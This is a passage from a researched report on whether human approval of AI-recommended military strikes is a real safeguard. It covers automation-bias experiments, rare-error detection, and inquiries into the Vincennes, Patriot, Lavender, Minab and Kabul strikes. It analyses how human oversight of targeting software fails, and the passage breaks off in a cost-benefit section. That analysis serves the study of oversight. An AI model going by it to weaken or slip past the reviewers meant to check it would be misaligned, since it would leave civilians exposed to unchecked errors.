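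No armed force appears to have published a comparison of this kind. Battlefield records may not supply the data for one, because weapons that operate with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, as Small Wars Journal points out. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones sent back no pictures, so even their makers could not have counted the drones' mistakes.

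## The case that human approval is a formality, and the experiments that test it

Campaigners, the Pentagon and the engineers who want faster weapons disagree about when a person should approve an attack. A fourth group doubts that approval does much good. They think people are poor at supervising machines, so requiring their approval can make a bad system look safe without making it safer.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes this argument about civilian government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). The paper examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, on software such as the programs that produce the risk scores US judges see before deciding whether to jail a defendant. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some rely on an official's discretion to overrule it, and some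 call for "meaningful" oversight. Under the last kind, the official should typically be free to overrule the software, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same when it calls for meaningful human control.

Green argues that none of these three conditions reliably helps. Judges can overrule risk scores, but they often do so to detain people the software would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. People have kept deferring to software despite training and explicit instructions to check it. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

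Green concludes from this that oversight rules give officials false comfort about adopting flawed software and shift the blame for its errors from the leaders who chose it to the front-line worker who approved its output. He would keep the person, but he wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. They would then submit that evidence for public approval.

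The evidence in his paper comes mostly from courts, police forces and laboratories, and predates the newest military experiments. His conclusion about false comfort also depends on what a government would have done without the rule. If an army would have bought the software anyway, adding a reviewer who catches a third of its errors is an improvement. The rule does harm if officials accept software that they would have rejected without a human check. That is a real danger when they reassure the public that a human is always in the loop.

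Researchers can measure whether approval is a formality. Suppose software proposes 100 buildings as targets and ten of them are wrong. An officer who approves all 100 stops no mistakes. An officer who rejects 20 at random looks more sceptical, but will stop only about two of the ten mistakes and lose about 18 lawful targets. Neither officer contributes any judgement, because each is as likely to approve a wrong proposal as a right one. To show that approval is more than a formality, an experiment has to find that people reject wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones.

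### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The largest military study so far found more distrust of targeting software than deference to it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", meaning reluctance to rely on software, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

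Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli law lecturer who co-wrote the paper, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He adds that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

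People approved fewer of the software's targets than of an analyst's, which is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests. It is weaker evidence that their approval protects anyone, because it does not show that they rejected the right targets. An officer who rejected 20 buildings at random would produce a similar result.

An American experiment comes closer to testing this, because its researchers knew which advice was wrong. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who defends the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to class an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human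 analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in an earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those rates seem low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would switch.

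The cadets therefore did better, but it is unclear why. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, close to chance. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but so might the kind of student West Point admits.

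A third experiment found no statistically significant effect of AI advice. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger, who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone, approached friendly troops. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the cadets chose correctly. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

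None of these three studies focused on experienced officers who approve strikes. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions, but did not test whether they could catch its mistakes.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, as when an officer bombs a building because the software wrongly labels it a headquarters, and errors of omission, as when the officer overlooks a clinic next door because the software did not flag it. The West Point experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it probably understates the problem.

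People may defer to a machine because they overlook signs of a mistake, because they think it is better than they are, or because accepting its answer takes less effort than working one out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The most alarming results come from a simulation of drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw a series of eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, and every image carried a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its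 opinions were random.

The first experiment used 135 university students, and the second used 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online participants in 67.3 per cent. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, and people almost always kept their answers when it agreed, so the loss across all trials was about half as large, roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

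Individual participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent, nobody told them which answers had been right, and the robot claimed it could process the images. The online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves and had no way to discover that they were wrong.

The Australian cadets also knew that their software could be wrong, so a warning alone cannot explain why they ignored its advice while Holbrook's participants deferred to theirs. A more likely reason is that the cadets could see what the stranger was holding, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that seeing the target matters more to a reviewer's decision than a reminder to be careful. The officer with the ranked list sees only the software's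 score and summary, and so is closer to Holbrook's participants.

Deference can also be hard to detect in overall results. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Participants in its experiment required fairly strong evidence when they had no recommendations. Recommendations made them more willing to say yes, but measures of their performance did not reveal the change. Experts were better at telling the cases apart, but their threshold shifted as much as novices' did. In targeting, a similar shift could lead an officer to approve more mistaken strikes as well as more lawful ones, and overall accuracy might barely change.

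*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, published in 2023, describes three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after they stopped using it. If an army relies on one system for long enough, its staff may no longer provide an independent check on that system.

These experiments test judgements of fact, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. Proportionality also involves a judgement of value, and some people are willing to take advice on values from a language model. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), 187 people, including scholars and clergy, compared answers by GPT-4 with those of the New York Times' ethics columnist. They rated the two as about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. Later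 models are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. But the dilemmas came from a newspaper column, so the result does not show how an officer would treat a model's advice that five civilian deaths are acceptable.

### Too little trust

People who reject good advice also make the human check less useful. In a strike, ignoring a correct warning that a building is a school could be as deadly as following a wrong recommendation to bomb it.

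Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that too little trust was much more common than too much. These figures probably overstate how often people trusted the AI too little. The researchers counted people as rejecting advice if they did not switch answers. The comparison covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519), so it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

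*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides better evidence that people misjudge when to trust AI. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, comparing people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

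Requiring people with AI advice to beat the AI alone is a deliberately demanding standard. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person advised by a more accurate AI could beat unaided people simply by always agreeing with it, which would leave little reason to involve the person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports the same pattern in earlier work on face matching, where people with AI advice did not beat the AI alone in any of the studies.

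Comparing the software's accuracy with and without human review is not quite the right standard for confirming attacks, because it usually treats all errors alike. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and an officer rejects 6 of the wrong ones but also 12 lawful ones. Total errors rise from 10 to 16, so the software would have scored better alone. But mistaken attacks fall from 10 to 4, and most people would accept that exchange unless the 12 lawful targets were urgent.

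The studies that Vaccaro and colleagues combined appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly involved AI much weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, better software should make the problem worse, because people will outperform it on fewer tasks. But a later reanalysis gives more reason for hope about what people can learn, and it bears on how armies might train reviewers.

### Errors that almost never come

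The advice in the West Point experiment and in Holbrook's drone simulation was right only about half the time. Software that bad would be useless to an army. Participants may also catch errors more easily when there are so many, since research on visual search suggests that people more often miss things that are rare.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect with driving hazards, X-rays of luggage and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners show it too.

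Inattention seems to be a large part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and traced most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An officer who has approved 300 correct proposals in a row may well have stopped paying attention by the 301st.

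Finding a weapon in an X-ray differs from finding a mistake in a target file, so Wolfe's percentages may not carry over to targeting. If they did, a reviewer of 1,000 proposals would have these results.

| | Half the proposals wrong | 1 in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 35 | 3 |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 465 | 7 |

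More accurate software still leads to fewer mistaken strikes, even though the reviewer becomes less careful and so a weaker safeguard. A force that tested its officers on software with frequent errors would conclude that they catch 93 per cent of mistakes, and would then rely on them in a war where they catch 70 per cent. The wartime figure could be even lower, because some laboratory studies have found that people miss 40 per cent or more of rare targets.

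### Short deadlines and confidence labels

The public survey from which the West Point researchers drew their civilians also tested the effect of difficulty. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of the advice they received. In the harder rounds, with less time or less visible aircraft, people switched after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers varied time and visibility together, so the effect of the deadline can't be separated from that of visibility.

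Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed to remember, so thinking longer could not recover it. Giving the officer with the ranked list four minutes instead of 20 seconds would not help either if the officer could read only the same summary.

Among the 9,000 adults, those with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after its advice. They switched 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, a short introductory course could make reviewers more deferential. The survey dates from 2022, before chatbots became widespread, so the same level of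 knowledge may have different effects now.

The survey and the West Point experiment also varied how the adviser was described. Some participants read that it had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. In the large public sample, the first description raised switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. It had a larger effect on the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing.

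Trusting a tested system more is sensible, and Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour. But the advice was random whichever label it carried, so the label gave the cadets no information. Something similar could happen in war if software passed its tests on one kind of terrain and an enemy then changed its camouflage. The label would still describe the tests accurately, but it would mislead the officer about the target on the screen.

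When Holbrook's robot agreed with people who then kept their answers, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the robot agreed at random. An officer who has already seen the software's answer may likewise be more certain because of it, so commanders should be wary of treating that certainty as separate evidence.

### What improves checking

A common suggestion is to make people judge a case before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues recommend either this or showing the advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own results suggest that judging first has a limited effect. Every participant gave an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Those who kept their answer had started out more confident (about 66 per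 cent on average) than those who changed it (about 49 per cent).

Having reviewers judge before they see the advice is therefore likely to help most when they have good independent information. It also leaves a record of how often they abandon their own view, which an armed force could compare with how often they were right to do so. None of these experiments compared this approach with showing the advice first, so none measured how much it would improve soldiers' decisions.

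Explanations have mixed effects. In the Israeli experiments, more detail closed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human analysts, and the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations made people evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But a participant who approves more strikes after reading an explanation may have understood the case better or may only have found the explanation persuasive. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results, may reconcile these findings. Teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone when people received both explanations and feedback on whether their decisions were right, but tended to do worse when people received explanations without feedback. The reanalysis compared different studies,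 so experiments that vary the feedback directly still need to confirm this.

Feedback is much harder to give in a war than in a laboratory, but armies can give it in training by using old cases that investigators have resolved.

Researchers have had little success in helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms. The equivalent for a targeting staff would be regular sessions with many known errors, which would lead them to reject more lawful targets. Because searching in pairs did not help, adding a second signature, an obvious way to strengthen approval, may also achieve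 little if both people expect the software to be right.

### An experiment that would settle more

Most people in these experiments were students, cadets or members of the public, and all of them knew that nobody would die. It is hard to predict how real stakes would change the results. Fear of killing civilians might make officers more careful, while anger, fatigue and a commander's impatience might make them less careful. The sessions were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too little time for anyone to get used to software that is nearly always right.

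A better experiment would take place during a long military exercise. Officers who approve strikes in their normal jobs would review realistic targets over several shifts, and the software would be wrong about once in 100 proposals. Only the organisers would know which proposals were wrong. As in any exercise, the officers would know there might be errors, but they would not know how many there were or that researchers were studying how many they caught.

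The organisers could assign officers at random to four groups. Two groups would have 20 seconds for each target and two would have four minutes. In each pair, one group would see only the software's summary, and the other would also have live video and could question an analyst. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 50 to 70 per cent, the experiment would need about 93 errors per group, and therefore about 9,300 proposals per group. If each officer reviewed 200 proposals, each group would need about 47 officers, and somewhat more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. Reviewing 200 proposals would take just over an hour at 20 seconds each and more than 13 hours at four minutes each, so the organisers would have to spread the 20-second groups' cases across the shifts.

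The main result would be how often each group approved right and wrong proposals. If officers with 20 seconds and a summary approved 97 per cent of the right ones and 94 per cent of the wrong ones, their approval would be close to a formality. If officers with four minutes and live video approved 95 per cent of the right ones and only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, a law could reasonably rely on their confirmation, as long as it also guaranteed them the time and the video.

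## What happened when soldiers acted on machine-chosen targets

Inquiries into mistaken strikes deal with trained crews in real wars, unlike most of the experiments on human approval. But each inquiry covers one event, and investigators can only estimate what would have happened with more time or better information. In some cases, software did not choose the target. The crew of an American cruiser misread correct data from their software in 1988, and software had no known part in a 2021 drone strike on Kabul.

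### The USS Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and sending a civilian code from its transponder, a radio that identifies an aircraft in reply to radar signals.

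The crew came to believe an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One operator reported a military code, which investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airport the airliner had just left. Others called out falling altitudes. Aegis had the right altitude, but the large shared screens did not show it. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, a sailor had to call up a number on a small screen and compare it with an earlier one.

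The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Captain Will Rogers decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. An officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. A sailor searched the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The crew sent radio warnings and got no reply, and Rogers authorised two missiles.

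Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress, "task fixation" and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role, since the crew expected an air attack and interpreted the reports to fit one. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with older equipment, judged that the same aircraft was no threat.

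The Vincennes is a poor example of deference to a computer, because the crew would have done better to trust their computer system, Aegis. But Aegis also made the mistake easier, because sailors had to do subtraction during a gunfight to find out whether an aircraft was climbing. They should not have had to, and the Navy's recommendations included putting altitude on the large screens.

### The Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

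Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve each shot. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world.

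The battery's crew saw the aircraft only as a symbol and a flight path on a screen. They checked for a friend-or-foe signal and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications gear had not arrived, so they had no direct link to a headquarters with a wider view of the sky. They had about a minute to decide. They followed their procedures and fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

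A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and did not teach them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew that shot down a British Tornado had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the software showed a ballistic missile heading for the battery. There was no missile, and interference between radars had probably created the track. With very little time, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the officer had in effect unknowingly approved a shot, and the battery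 fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It found that friend-or-foe identification had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the Army's training, which had taught crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only 11 targets, including nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly jets. With some 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone eventually.

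The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It had good reason to ask for more than human approval, because a person had approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Much of what the public knows about Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from anonymous officers. +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants, and the Gospel, which proposed buildings as targets.

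Officers said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. After staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found about 90 per cent correct, the army allowed officers to act on the list without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers also said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

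If these figures are right and the sample was representative, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. The review, which checked that the target was male, would have caught very few of the mistakes, because most of the people Lavender wrongly marked would also have been men.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must examine each target individually to check that it meets the rules. Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use its output, but they disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully anyone checked the targets.

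The Gospel is better documented because Israeli officials have discussed it openly. In November 2023 the army said on its website that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that a targeting system produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. These statements confirm the speed but do not include an error rate.

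Since then, reporting has confirmed that the army uses AI widely, but it has not confirmed the most serious claims about Lavender. In 2025 Microsoft acknowledged supplying Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people. The journalists Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke reported that February that software had linked several people to a spreadsheet of about 1,000 names, which was actually a list of students taking exams. An intelligence officer who had the document and enough time to read it caught the mistake.

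Neither the 10 per cent error rate nor the 20-second figure has been officially confirmed, and no inquiry appears to have published findings on either system. Later articles can make the evidence look broader than it is. Responsible Statecraft describes approvals as a few seconds of rubber-stamping, but its source is +972. Gault writes that the Israeli military told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but this came from unnamed officers, and the army officially says the opposite.

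### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school stood beside, or within, a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

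Reports differ on software's role in choosing the site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said the compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command had built over decades. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both could be true, since software can recommend an entry that a person put into a database years earlier.

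There was plenty of evidence that the site included a school. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Iranian business listings also included the school. The military missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report of technical failures.

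The people checking the target had far longer than the Patriot crews. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for software to compare new and old satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to recheck old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

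In March, a preliminary US inquiry found that American forces were responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch argues that relying on such data shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. President Trump had blamed Iran, but Iranian state television showed fragments of a Tomahawk missile, and ProPublica notes that the United States was the only country in the fighting known to have Tomahawks. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told the Californian broadcaster KEYT that the delay since then was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers. The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that the administration had not released findings or directly accepted blame. The inquiry was still unpublished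 in late October.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, has confirmed that US forces used several advanced AI tools to sift data, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The ignored warnings and Maven's recommendation of the site, by contrast, are allegations from unnamed sources. No public evidence shows that a large language model chose the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, but their conclusions are not public.

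Albergotti goes further and writes that the early speculation about AI was wrong. He argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared images or searched the internet. This is true of software that has current images and instructions to compare them, but software that relies on an old database will repeat the database's errors. He was also writing in March, before investigators had sent their findings to Central Command.

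Critics of Maven also cite test results from a 2024 report, repeated by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. These figures are too old to describe the current software. They also measure how well it identifies objects, while the mistake at Minab was about what a building was for.

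### Checking a thousand targets in a day

Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot in the Iran campaign. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. They are probably right, but if a target file describes a school as a naval base, a person who approves the target will still bomb the school. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the congressional hearing on 16 September linked their doubts about human approval to the fact that AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets, which leaves people less time to intervene.

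The witnesses at the hearing mostly gave warnings rather than measurements. According to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university ethics centre. Nobody testified for the Pentagon, which has the data on how long reviewers spent on targets and how many they rejected.

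Suppose an analyst who knows the area needed an hour, with recent images and maps, to check each target from the first day of the war. Checking a thousand targets would then take 1,000 hours, though staff could do some of that work before the war. In US Army exercises, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched a staff of 2,000. A cell that size would need about four days of 12-hour shifts to check the targets, while the staff of 2,000 would need half an hour. Nobody outside the military knows how many people checked targets for the Iran campaign, but a force that uses software to shrink its staff also loses people who could have checked the software's work.

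The witnesses' concern applies best to targets that software finds during the fighting. It applies less well to Minab, because the compound had probably been on a list for years and analysts could have rechecked it in peacetime. But if staff did skip the warnings to save time, the speed of the campaign contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon was also less able to prevent such mistakes because, according to Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back an office that Congress created to protect civilians from accidental targeting.

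Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Decoder describes a similar proposal, in which software would compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. This check is sensible and would probably have flagged the school. It would not have helped if staff were already ignoring warnings, unless a warning also blocked the strike until someone had dealt with it.

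### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

There is no public report that software chose the car. US forces had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Corolla in another attack, and they began following Ahmadi's after it stopped at a building they associated with the group. They watched it for about eight hours on live video from several drones. They saw men loading containers into the car and believed these were explosives, but the containers almost certainly held water.

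Commanders approved the strike once Ahmadi pulled into a courtyard. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed it and found no violation of law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss. He recommended having someone present whose job was to challenge the team's assumptions.

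These people had a live view of the target and far more than the four minutes that would satisfy most critics of quick approvals. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they mistakenly fitted ambiguous evidence to a threat they already expected.

### Which errors could a better-informed person have stopped?

More time or independent information would probably have had the following effects in the six cases. These are judgements, and only the one about time in the Tornado case comes from an official inquiry.

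| Case | Source of the error | Would more time have helped? | Would independent information have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew misread correct data | Possibly | Yes, such as the USS Sides's assessment |
| Tornado | Software misclassified the jet | Probably | Probably, from a link to headquarters |
| F/A-18 | Software showed a false missile, and an officer's order set off an automatic launch | Possibly | Probably, from another radar |
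| Lavender, if the officers' account is right | Software marked the wrong people | Only if officers also saw the underlying data | For some targets, but nobody has published how many |
| Minab | Outdated intelligence, which software may have passed on | Not by itself, since staff had days or years | Yes, from recent images or a public map |
| Kabul | People misread what they saw | Probably not | Probably, by finding out whose office the driver had visited |

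Independent information would probably have helped in every case. Extra time alone would have been less useful, because the people at Kabul and Minab had time and did not use it to question what they believed. This is consistent with the drone-strike simulation, in which participants could not recall a forgotten symbol by thinking longer. More screens do not provide independent information if everyone watching them starts from the same assumption. In Kabul, more drones gave the team more views of the car but no new reason to doubt who was driving it.

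People caused the errors on the Vincennes and in Kabul, and probably the underlying one at Minab, so supporters of automatic weapons can fairly cite these cases. A program that followed Aegis's data and had a rule against attacking climbing aircraft that sent civilian codes would have spared Flight 655. The Patriot cases weaken their argument, since the software was wrong both times and White was killed without anyone deciding to fire. Taking people out of the decision would have prevented some of these deaths and made others more likely. Software that could only veto attacks might have saved the airliner and the school without creating a new way to kill anyone by mistake.

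### The strikes nobody hears about

These cases cannot show how often human approval prevents mistakes, because they became known through deaths. When an officer rejects a bad target, there is usually no inquiry. The Israeli officer who recognised the exam list is a rare public example of someone catching a mistake. Armed forces may have caught thousands of similar mistakes or very few.

Mistaken strikes can stay hidden too. The Patriot shootdowns killed allied airmen whose governments wanted answers, and journalists reached Ahmadi's family within days. A family in a place that reporters cannot enter may never learn why a missile hit their house. So the known cases probably overrepresent victims who were noticed by powerful institutions or foreign journalists.

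The people who know most about these cases also have reasons to be selective in what they say. The US military itself investigated the Vincennes and Kabul strikes. Jack Shanahan, whom Albergotti quotes on Minab, was the founding director of Project Maven. The officers who spoke to +972 may have wanted to shift blame to a machine or a policy. Their accounts may still be true, but outsiders have few records to check them against.

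An armed force may be unable to tell what part software played in its own strikes. The Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used in reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. Without a record of what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw, investigators cannot tell whether the software caused an error or the reviewer missed one.

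## Why confirmation matters most where the worst outcome is catastrophic

In the experiments and inquiries, reviewers caught anywhere from almost none of the mistakes to most of them. Even a poor reviewer may be worth having if one mistake could do enough damage. A check that catches one error in twenty is a nuisance when the likely error is a drone wasting its warhead on a rock, but it could be very valuable when the error is a false warning of nuclear attack.

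### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose software proposes attacks, and a share p of its proposals are wrong. If nobody checks them, each wrong one causes a loss L. A reviewer who stops a share c of the wrong ones prevents an average loss of p·c·L per proposal.

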